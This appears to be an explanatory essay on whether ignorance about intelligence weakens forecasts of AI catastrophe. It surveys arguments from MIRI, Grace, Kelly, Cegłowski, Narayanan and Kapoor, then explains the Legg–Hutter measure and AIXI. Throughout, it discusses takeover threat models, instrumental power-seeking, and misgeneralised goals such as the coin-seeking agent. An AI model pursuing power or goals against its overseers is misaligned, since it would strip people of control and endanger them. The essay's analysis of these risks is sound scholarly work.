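# What is not known about intelligence, and whether it undercuts forecasts of AI risk

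## What forecasts of AI catastrophe assume about intelligence

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. The worry is about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts Good's 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

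Estimates of the danger vary widely. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments soon step in, according to MIRI's *The Problem*. Typical members of the expert groups in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* give figures more like 0.4% to 5%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Skeptics focus on the first of these, arguing that nobody understands intelligence well enough to forecast that a machine will have enough of it to overpower humanity. How much this objection weakens the forecasts depends on which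 claims about intelligence they need.

### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, solve problems and reach goals. A visitor to a strange city uses it to work out the bus map and, when a line is closed, to find another way to the hotel. This definition leaves open whether intelligence is one ability or many, and researchers have proposed stricter, mathematical definitions. Even the people most worried about AI do not claim to know what intelligence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), treat the word as a label for something real that science does not yet understand well. As evidence that it is real, they point out in the book's online supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees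 none.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question. The chess program Stockfish will beat any human player either way. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities that could let AI escape human control by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so their definition does not assume that the system feels anything.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A single system could do a firm's accounts, draft a contract and learn the filing system. Definitions differ in what they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one standard that requires a system to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and another that requires only the versatility of a well-educated adult. The definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as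 the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) range from one based on usefulness in industrial and military operations to one that requires a "strong AI" to be conscious. Two forecasters who both expect AGI by 2030 may therefore expect quite different systems.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. The chess program Stockfish is already far better than human players at chess. A superintelligence would also be far better than chemists, generals, negotiators and programmers at their work.

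Older systems are a poor guide to how far AI is from either. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, reliably failed at longer tasks. As of December 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics.

### The basic argument in four premises

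Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, reconstructed the usual case for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), based on her reading and many conversations with people who work on the problem. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) In 2024 she published a revised version at AI Impacts with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. Together, the two versions yield four premises.

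1. People will at some point build superhuman AI, which can match the best human at nearly every task and do some tasks far better than anyone.
2. At least some of these systems will have goals, in the sense that they will systematically choose actions that make certain states of the world more likely.
3. Those goals will probably be bad. A world that satisfied them would be about as bad, by human lights, as one in which humanity had died out.
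4. Superior intelligence will win these systems control over the future, and they will use it to reach their goals.

It follows that superhuman AI leads to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Grace and her co-authors assume no such effort because they want to help people decide whether to make one.

Premises 2 and 3 are mostly about motives. Companies will pay for systems that pursue objectives on their own, and training may produce such systems even where nobody intends it. The objectives may also be the wrong ones, because nobody has a description of what humans want that a machine could follow, and training can instill something other than what the trainers intended. In a small example that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent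 ignored it and went to the old spot.

Another reason to fear bad goals is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all seek them. Philosophers disagree about how well this idea supports the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of its leading defenses establishes a version strong enough to support that argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that rational agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power by default, but grants that earlier work had not given this claim a satisfactory formal statement. This disagreement could continue unchanged even if everyone agreed about the nature of intelligence.

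Premises 1 and 4 depend on what intelligence turns out to be like. Premise 1 holds only if people can build the human range of abilities into a machine and then exceed it, and premise 4 only if the extra ability gives the machine a large enough advantage in a struggle for control. MIRI would add premise 2, because it considers solving problems over a long time horizon to be essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. On that view, anyone who builds a very capable planner has built something with goals.

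One of Grace's tests shows how much the argument for AI catastrophe depends on assumptions about intelligence. She runs the same argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals that are not humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people do not generally think of them as a threat to human existence. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who restrain them, or that corporations are not smart enough to pose such a threat. But then the argument about AI has to include those differences among its premises, and someone has to defend the claim about intelligence.

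### Four assumptions about intelligence

Premises 1 and 4 depend on four assumptions: that intelligence is one ability, which engineers can raise; that a computer can have it; that it can go far beyond the human level; and that more of it brings more power.

**One assumption is that intelligence is a single ability that engineers can raise.** Phrases like "human-level" and "smarter than human" imply that it can be measured on a single scale. This assumption matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. That loop leads to superintelligence only if progress at designing AI carries over into strategy, persuasion, engineering and other abilities, either within one system or in the systems it designs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the single scale. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many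 kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any single measure of it would be arbitrary. It also argues that AI will probably combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, that their argument doesn't need the scale. It is hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but not if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. Their argument requires only that AI surpass people at skills of immense practical importance. This assumption is much safer than the original, but it makes forecasting harder work, because the forecaster now has to say which skills those are and give a reason to expect progress in each.

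**A computer can be intelligent.** Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, so anything that does that work is intelligent, whatever it is made of. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common on the inside, but all of them are engines because they turn other energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any person can, and Stockfish steers a chessboard toward checkmate. This definition usefully keeps disputes about "true" intelligence out of the forecast, but it doesn't establish that computers can do all the predicting and steering that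 people do.

Strictly stated, forecasts of AI catastrophe assume that whatever brains do when they predict and steer is computable, or that something computable can do the job as well. The term "computable" is defined using the Turing machine, an idealized computer that Turing described in 1936. It works like a clerk with a pencil, an endless strip of squared paper and a fixed list of rules, who looks at one square at a time and writes, erases or moves along as the rules direct. A problem is computable if some such clerk, with enough time and paper, would always finish with the right answer. Long multiplication is computable, but the general problem of telling whether a frozen program will ever finish is not, because no fixed procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Some doubts about AI do not depend on computability. Brookings cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that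 general intelligence requires sentience, and the computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who argue that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence.

**Intelligence can go far beyond the human level.** MIRI gives several reasons to expect no ceiling at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. AI has already passed the human level in the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days, without studying any human games.

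These are good reasons to doubt that human biology marks a limit, but they don't show how far above human performance it is possible to go. Grace calls this room for improvement headroom and expects it to vary from task to task. There is none in tic-tac-toe, where people already play perfectly. There is little in the design of forks, which she puts at 95% as good as they can be, and probably little in long-range weather forecasting, because the weather is chaotic. Other tasks have no headroom left because doing them better is intractable, meaning that it is computable in principle but the time or memory needed grows too fast with the size of the problem. A courier who looks for the shortest round by comparing every possible order of stops has about 3.6 million orders to compare for ten stops and more than two billion billion for twenty. A computer twenty-one times as fast could then handle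 only one more stop in the same time. Couriers get by with rounds slightly longer than the best one, so intractability limits useful answers less than perfect ones. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she does not think this is obvious.

**More intelligence brings more power.** The simplest case for this is what AI Impacts calls the second species argument: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so a new "species" with abilities superior to theirs would dominate humans. Grace thinks this gets the history wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over generations,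 and hardly at all from his own intelligence. More intelligent animals also don't always dominate much less intelligent ones, as with elephants and gnats.

If Grace is right, a machine somewhat smarter than a person should be able to do somewhat more than a person, but far less than a civilization. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She finds this only partly reassuring, because AI systems are probably better placed than people to absorb human knowledge and to coordinate with one another.

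How much a forecast depends on these last two assumptions varies with how AI is supposed to take control. In a fast takeover, one system or a few soon outclass all of humanity, either through weapons and strategies that people could not match or through a rapid cycle of self-improvement. This requires a great deal of room to outperform humans at the particular tasks involved, and intelligence that can make up for a lack of money, allies and legal rights. In a gradual takeover, AI systems accumulate resources and influence over years, and a modest advantage could be enough if there were very many of them and people kept putting them in charge of things. Grace suggests looking at the total amount of thinking that AI adds to the world. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations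 probably could. Where the first superhuman systems would fall in that range is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the four premises.

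## The skeptics' case that too little is known to forecast

Skeptics doubt that anyone can answer that question. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski compares the problem to one that physicists faced at Los Alamos. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, they had to consider whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough fuse and release energy, so the fireball might have started a self-sustaining reaction. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. An intelligence explosion would also be a runaway reaction, but Cegłowski thinks people understand minds about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood matter.

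Skeptics often treat three separate complaints as one: that nobody has defined intelligence, that nobody knows how it works, and that nobody knows its limits. A nineteenth-century doctor could measure a fever to a fraction of a degree without knowing what had caused it. And a company that built a superintelligence by trial and error would have shown that doing so didn't require a theory of intelligence, but it still wouldn't know what the machine could eventually do.

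Each complaint also counts against a different part of the argument for catastrophe. Without a definition of intelligence, it is unclear what someone who forecasts "superhuman AI" is predicting. If no one knows how intelligence works, there is little to support the premise that people will build such an AI, and if no one knows its upper limit, there is little to support the premise that the AI will win control of the future.

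All three appear in Kevin Kelly's 2017 *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*. Kelly listed five assumptions behind the expectation of an AI takeover and countered them with five claims that he thought had more evidence.

| What believers assume, according to Kelly | What Kelly holds instead |
| --- | --- |
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
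| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit any copy of human thinking in another material |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

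Kelly wrote that the assumptions might come true but that no evidence yet supported them, so he called the superhuman AI of these forecasts a myth. His objection to the claim of exponential growth was about AI as it stood in 2017. The experts he asked told him that they had no metric for intelligence, and the only exponential growth he could find was in the resources going into AI.

### Intelligence has no agreed definition

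Kelly's case against a single scale of intelligence starts with animals. If intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. Zoologists have many measures of particular kinds of thinking, but none that ranks all animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other ways. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each ability gets.

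Kelly expects AI to develop as machinery did. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. He expects AI to come likewise as hundreds of new kinds of mind, many of them superhuman at something. He thinks human minds are specialized too, as does Yann LeCun, who denies that general intelligence exists.

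Cegłowski argues that "general intelligence" has no settled meaning. Depending on who uses the term and for what, it can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behavior, proficiency with language or a knack for correct predictions. He argues that because people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, they do not know whether it is a quantity that can be maximized. The human level might be a compromise, in which more of one mental strength means less of another. He also suggests, not entirely seriously, that existential despair might cripple any mind much smarter than a person's.

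Keith Adams, an engineer who was involved in starting Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, puts the point most strictly in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published by the venture capital firm Pebblebed. He contrasts intelligence with hardness, which does have a technical meaning in computer science, where a hard problem is roughly an intractable one. Hardness is a property of the problem, so it doesn't depend on how clever the solver is. For example, no known method of finding the courier's shortest round is both fast and always right, and nearly everyone who studies the question believes that no such method exists, though this remains unproved.

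Researchers can prove theorems about hardness, but Adams holds that no concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science would let them do the same for intelligence, for instance by computing bounds on what it can do or testing whether a system has it. Abbreviations such as AGI only make the word sound more technical. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI and who is among those most worried about it, relies on his intuitions about what "smart" means when he talks about AGI. So Adams calls the probability of doom "a type error, not a number". A type error occurs when a program applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, such as taking the square root of a word. He concludes that fears of superintelligence are not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures such as a ban on whole branches of research, and that anyone who wants such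 measures should first produce a formal theory as rigorous as the theory of hardness.

The missing definition also causes a practical problem for forecasters, who need questions with clear answers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example from the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus asked when machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans, and defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of this by 2040 at 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsurprised, because the definition requires so little. A machine that passes those exams might not be able to replace a single professional. Defining parity by exam performance gave forecasters a question they could settle, but it no longer covered what people worried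 about AI wanted to know.

They respond by dropping the word "intelligence". They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute humanity's power to accumulated knowledge and tools, not to biology. They see no useful sense of "intelligent" in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

Without the word, the worry about AI is that systems grow more capable, their capability gives them more power, and people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. They think people can keep capable systems from gaining too much power by limiting what they have access to and by auditing and monitoring them, much as companies already limit what employees and software can do. They say people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on limiting AI's power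 and rely instead on making all-powerful systems benevolent. So faster progress in AI is not, by itself, evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They made this explicit in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many readers had warmed to their essay because GPT-5, a new OpenAI model, disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had probably misunderstood the essay.

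### Nobody knows what building it would take

In his comparison with alchemy, Cegłowski gives the alchemists some credit. They kept laboratory notebooks, asked good questions and were right that matter consists of tiny particles. But their instruments were too crude to capture the gas that escaped from reactions, so they could not show that the products weigh as much as the ingredients. They were also misled by mercury, which seemed deeply significant to them because it is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature, but is not very interesting chemically.

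People who study the mind also have clues. Intelligent creatures sleep and dream, children need years of play before they can reason well, and some computer programs process images somewhat as the visual system does. Nobody knows which of these clues is like the alchemists' mercury. An alchemist could regard both a stone and a piece of wood as "substance" without knowing that the wood was vastly more complex. Someone who assumes that a mind is a large version of a present-day program could be making the same mistake.

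Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, responded in 2026 to a forecast by employees of the AI company Anthropic, who had said publicly that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine or knows whether one is possible, and that if it is, many key innovations are still missing. He does not think larger language models will supply them. He does expect the pursuit of superintelligence to cause harm, but mostly through reckless experiments and cyberattacks.

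When skeptics object that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, the usual answer is that AI will find out how through recursive self-improvement. Newport considers this a way to avoid the technical details. Cegłowski objected more specifically that brains are too densely interconnected for a person to find the part of his own brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best surgeon who ever lived. He argued that runaway self-improvement requires a feature that can be improved again and again and that makes the AI better at improving itself. Trained neural networks did not appear to him to have such a feature, since in 2016 the way to improve them was to train them on more data.

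Kelly sees no evidence that a mind can produce a better mind just by thinking about it, and plenty of evidence that creating new kinds of mind also takes experiments, data, and trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that researchers are poor judges of how far their own field has to go. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. Researchers have made much progress since then, but have repeatedly thought they were near the end and found that they weren't. What looks like one remaining step may be many. For instance, language models can already learn some tasks from few examples, an ability often named as the missing ingredient, but there may be no single algorithm that does this for every task.

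They write in their guide that they have since come to see far more unsolved research problems on the way to self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, includes an August 2026 essay that reports early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But their view does not depend on whether AI can improve itself, because an AI that improved its own design would still face obstacles outside that design, such as the need to learn from real use and the pace at which organizations change.

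Some skeptics extend the argument from building AI to making it safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares work on AGI safety to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

### Nobody knows where the ceiling is

Cegłowski grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level and that there is no reason to think people are near the limit. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this "an empirical question that we don't know how to answer". A forecast of takeover depends heavily on the answer, since a mind at the low end of that range might be no more dangerous than a talented person.

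A mind far more intelligent than ours might still fail to control people, because being smarter than another creature does not guarantee being able to think like it. Cegłowski's example is the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could have studied feline psychology for his whole career and still failed to persuade an unwilling cat. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the example ten years later.

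Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, Kelly argues, so it would be strange if reason were not. He asks what evidence there is that its limit is well above the human level. He also thinks that the practical limits on a superintelligence would come from outside it. He calls the contrary belief, that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, "thinkism". Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything published and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and cells take days or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check against reality that the omission did not matter.

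Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ceiling task by task. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human performance and argues that most tasks are not like chess, where the limit is computation and a faster machine wins easily. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and in writing it is something intrinsic to the task.

Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into two predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The other is that it will do no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In both cases they expect skilled people to be close to the "irreducible error", which is due to chance and which no amount of thought removes. They do not regard this limit as permanent,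 since better polls improve forecasts, but they think people with good tools will benefit from such improvements as much as AI does.

The skeptics think existing tests of persuasion do not settle the second prediction. In one set of tests, some subjects were only asked to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give their £20 bonus to charity. Persuading someone to do either is far from persuading them to do something dangerous.

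Some of these arguments about the ceiling rest on more than ignorance. Cegłowski says only that nobody knows where the ceiling is, while Kelly suspects that it may be near. Narayanan and Kapoor predict where it lies for two tasks that are important in stories of AI takeover. Adams also makes a positive claim, that hard problems would constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people. Evidence could show claims like these to be wrong, but it could not test Cegłowski's agnosticism in the same way.

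### Impossible, distant or beyond forecasting

Skeptics draw conclusions of very different strength from the same complaints. A few hold that superintelligence cannot exist. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They reject the label of AI skeptics, however, because they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist, argues that hardware limits will prevent even AGI. Such claims of impossibility require a positive argument about what minds or machines cannot do, because ignorance alone cannot support them.

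Others, including Newport, hold that superintelligence is a long way off, if it is possible at all. But "many innovations away" is also a forecast, and making it requires some idea of how many innovations are missing and how quickly people or AI systems might find them.

The most modest skeptics say only that confident forecasts are unwarranted. Cegłowski settles on this view. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is interesting to think about but impossible to test by experiment with current technology. Adams reaches the same conclusion when he complains that the fears are not falsifiable.

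Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of this argument. They argue that a well-founded probability requires either a record of similar cases, such as the accident data an insurer uses to price a car policy, or a precise model, such as the model of the deck a poker player uses to work out the odds. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their figures are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Multiplying such a figure by the value of everything at stake gives a result that only looks rigorous.

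Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects how events might unfold, and measurements made today would do little to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger from misaligned AI resembles the asteroid, so they want governments to work on reducing the uncertainty rather than act on a guess.

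The claim that nobody can forecast AI catastrophe is hard to refute because it is so weak. Proof that superintelligence is possible, or that human ability is nowhere near the limit, would not refute it. A critic has to supply a basis for the probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. But someone who makes this claim cannot then be confident that catastrophe won't happen, and Kelly admits as much. He considers a superhuman takeover highly unlikely, but puts its probability above zero "because we know so little about what intelligence is". This does not settle whether ignorance should lower an estimate of the risk at all.

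It is hard to tell how many skeptics belong to each camp, because the published surveys of AI risk skepticism classify arguments and do not poll the people who make them. The surveys were also written by critics of the skeptics. In an earlier paper also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts about three dozen objections into six categories. "Superintelligence is Impossible" is among the technical objections, while "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" are among the objections about priorities. Yampolskiy says the claim that superintelligence is too far off is frequent. He and Vemir Ambartsoumean say the same in their 2023 survey, which also has a separate section on the appeal to ignorance, titled "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry".

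The closest thing to a collective verdict in either survey dates from 2009, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy compares people who deny the dangers of existing AI to those who deny climate change, but he accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable name for doubts about superintelligence. He concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker and that nobody can test the safety of a system that does not exist.

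## The opposing case that enough is known to be concerned

Most people who worry about AI concede that nobody understands minds as well as the physicists at Los Alamos understood nuclear reactions. But they don't think engineers need a theory of intelligence to build a dangerous system, or that anyone needs one to see that such a system is possible.

### Building without a theory

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can build intelligent machines without first defining or understanding intelligence, just as people lit fires long before anyone understood combustion. A fire can burn down a house even if the person who lit it doesn't know how combustion works. The danger from an AI likewise depends on what it can do, so showing that nobody knows what intelligence is does not show that people are safe from it.

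Recent AI systems fit this pattern, as their developers built them without an agreed theory of intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give examples of what these systems have done in *From AGI to ASI*, a report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised. AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them.

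Some philosophers object that performance is not enough to show intelligence. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which attempts to define machine intelligence, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reply that they do not care how a system works inside if it can solve a huge range of problems. If "understanding" improves performance, a test of performance will detect it, and if it doesn't, it has no practical consequences. Performance is the right standard for forecasting harm, though it may not satisfy philosophers of mind.

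People learned to use fire without a theory of how it worked, but trial and error doesn't always succeed. Alchemists also experimented for centuries without a theory, and they never made gold. The case for expecting trial and error to work in AI rests mostly on how well it has worked so far, and no one can tell from that record where the successes will stop.

The field also has some theory. Developers train AI systems to predict by having them assign probabilities to possible outcomes and scoring them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a gray sky and an 80% chance of rain if the sky is gray, and it turns out gray and wet. The forecaster gave that combination a probability of 40%, and the logarithm of 0.4 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.5 and 0.8, so the score is the same whether one treats the weather as one question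 or two. As *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, mathematicians knew about logarithmic scoring long before ChatGPT, and someone who knew the theory could have guessed that this scoring would work well for training a predictor. The theory does not show how good the predictions can get.

### Human intelligence as an existence proof

The oldest argument that machines could surpass people starts from the human brain. Brains are physical objects, so intelligence is physically possible. Evolution produced them without foresight, so making an intelligent thing does not require understanding it. Evolution also worked under limits that engineers mostly escape. MIRI points to the narrow birth canal and slow neurons, and a brain also has only about twenty watts to run on. It would be a strange coincidence if the best intelligence evolution produced under those limits were also the best possible.

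*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* observes that the genes that let people chip handaxes also let them make spears and bows, and that more or less the same genes produced the brains that invented agriculture and nuclear reactors. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they were good at designing reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has regularities that people could come to understand, since evolution, a blind search, could hardly have found something that worked so widely if there were no structure to find.

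The changes that made humans more capable than chimpanzees may also have been small. Human brains look broadly like chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger, and *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* suggests that AI might need only a little more scale to close its remaining gap with humans. The same page says that the design underlying ChatGPT may instead be too shallow and lack some important component. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about differences between people. Researchers vary only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Some of that gap presumably comes from luck, funding and good colleagues, so it is weak evidence about what a better brain would achieve.

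The existence proof is a strong argument against the view that the human level is a natural ceiling. It is a much weaker guide to timing, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, and nobody knows how much of that search engineers can skip. It also doesn't answer Cegłowski's question of how far above the human level the ceiling is.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

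Adams complained that no concept in mathematics or computer science lets anyone prove theorems about intelligence, but Legg and Hutter proposed a candidate in 2007. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what the definitions had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

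In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

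The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The other parts are as follows.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out.
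- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 has the same first four terms, and its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring the simpler rule.

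A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent gets a reward for pressing the left of two buttons. In the second, it gets a reward for pressing a different button from last time. The third is chess. There are two agents, a chess program that presses buttons at random and a simple learner that cannot play chess. The complexities here are invented, and real ones would be much larger.

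| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press the left button | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Switch buttons every time | 5 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.079 | 0.138 |

The learner scores much higher than the chess program. Perfect chess adds only about 0.001 to the chess program's score, because the rules of chess take a relatively long program to describe. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below an agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

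The measure also ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. The agent with the table cannot learn to alternate between two buttons because it does not remember its last move, but an agent that remembers its last two moves can. That second agent fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward at once. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns about sixteen times as much. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb to get the larger reward.

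The weights are the most disputed part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without some unequal weighting, however, the measure would be subject to the "no free lunch" theorem, which applies to averages that weight all problems equally.

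Legg and Hutter also do not know how a person would score on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses, so Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms. This matters for forecasts of AI risk, which are about systems "far above the human level". The measure gives that phrase a meaning in principle, but nobody has worked out where the human level falls on it.

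### AIXI and its defects

Hutter had earlier described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he calls AIXI. It chooses each action in three steps.

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and starts by giving each one the weight 2^(−K).
2. It updates those weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Hypotheses that predicted its observations and rewards badly lose weight.
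3. It considers every possible course of future interaction, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the updated weights.

AIXI explores when it expects the information to pay off later, and stops once it is certain enough.

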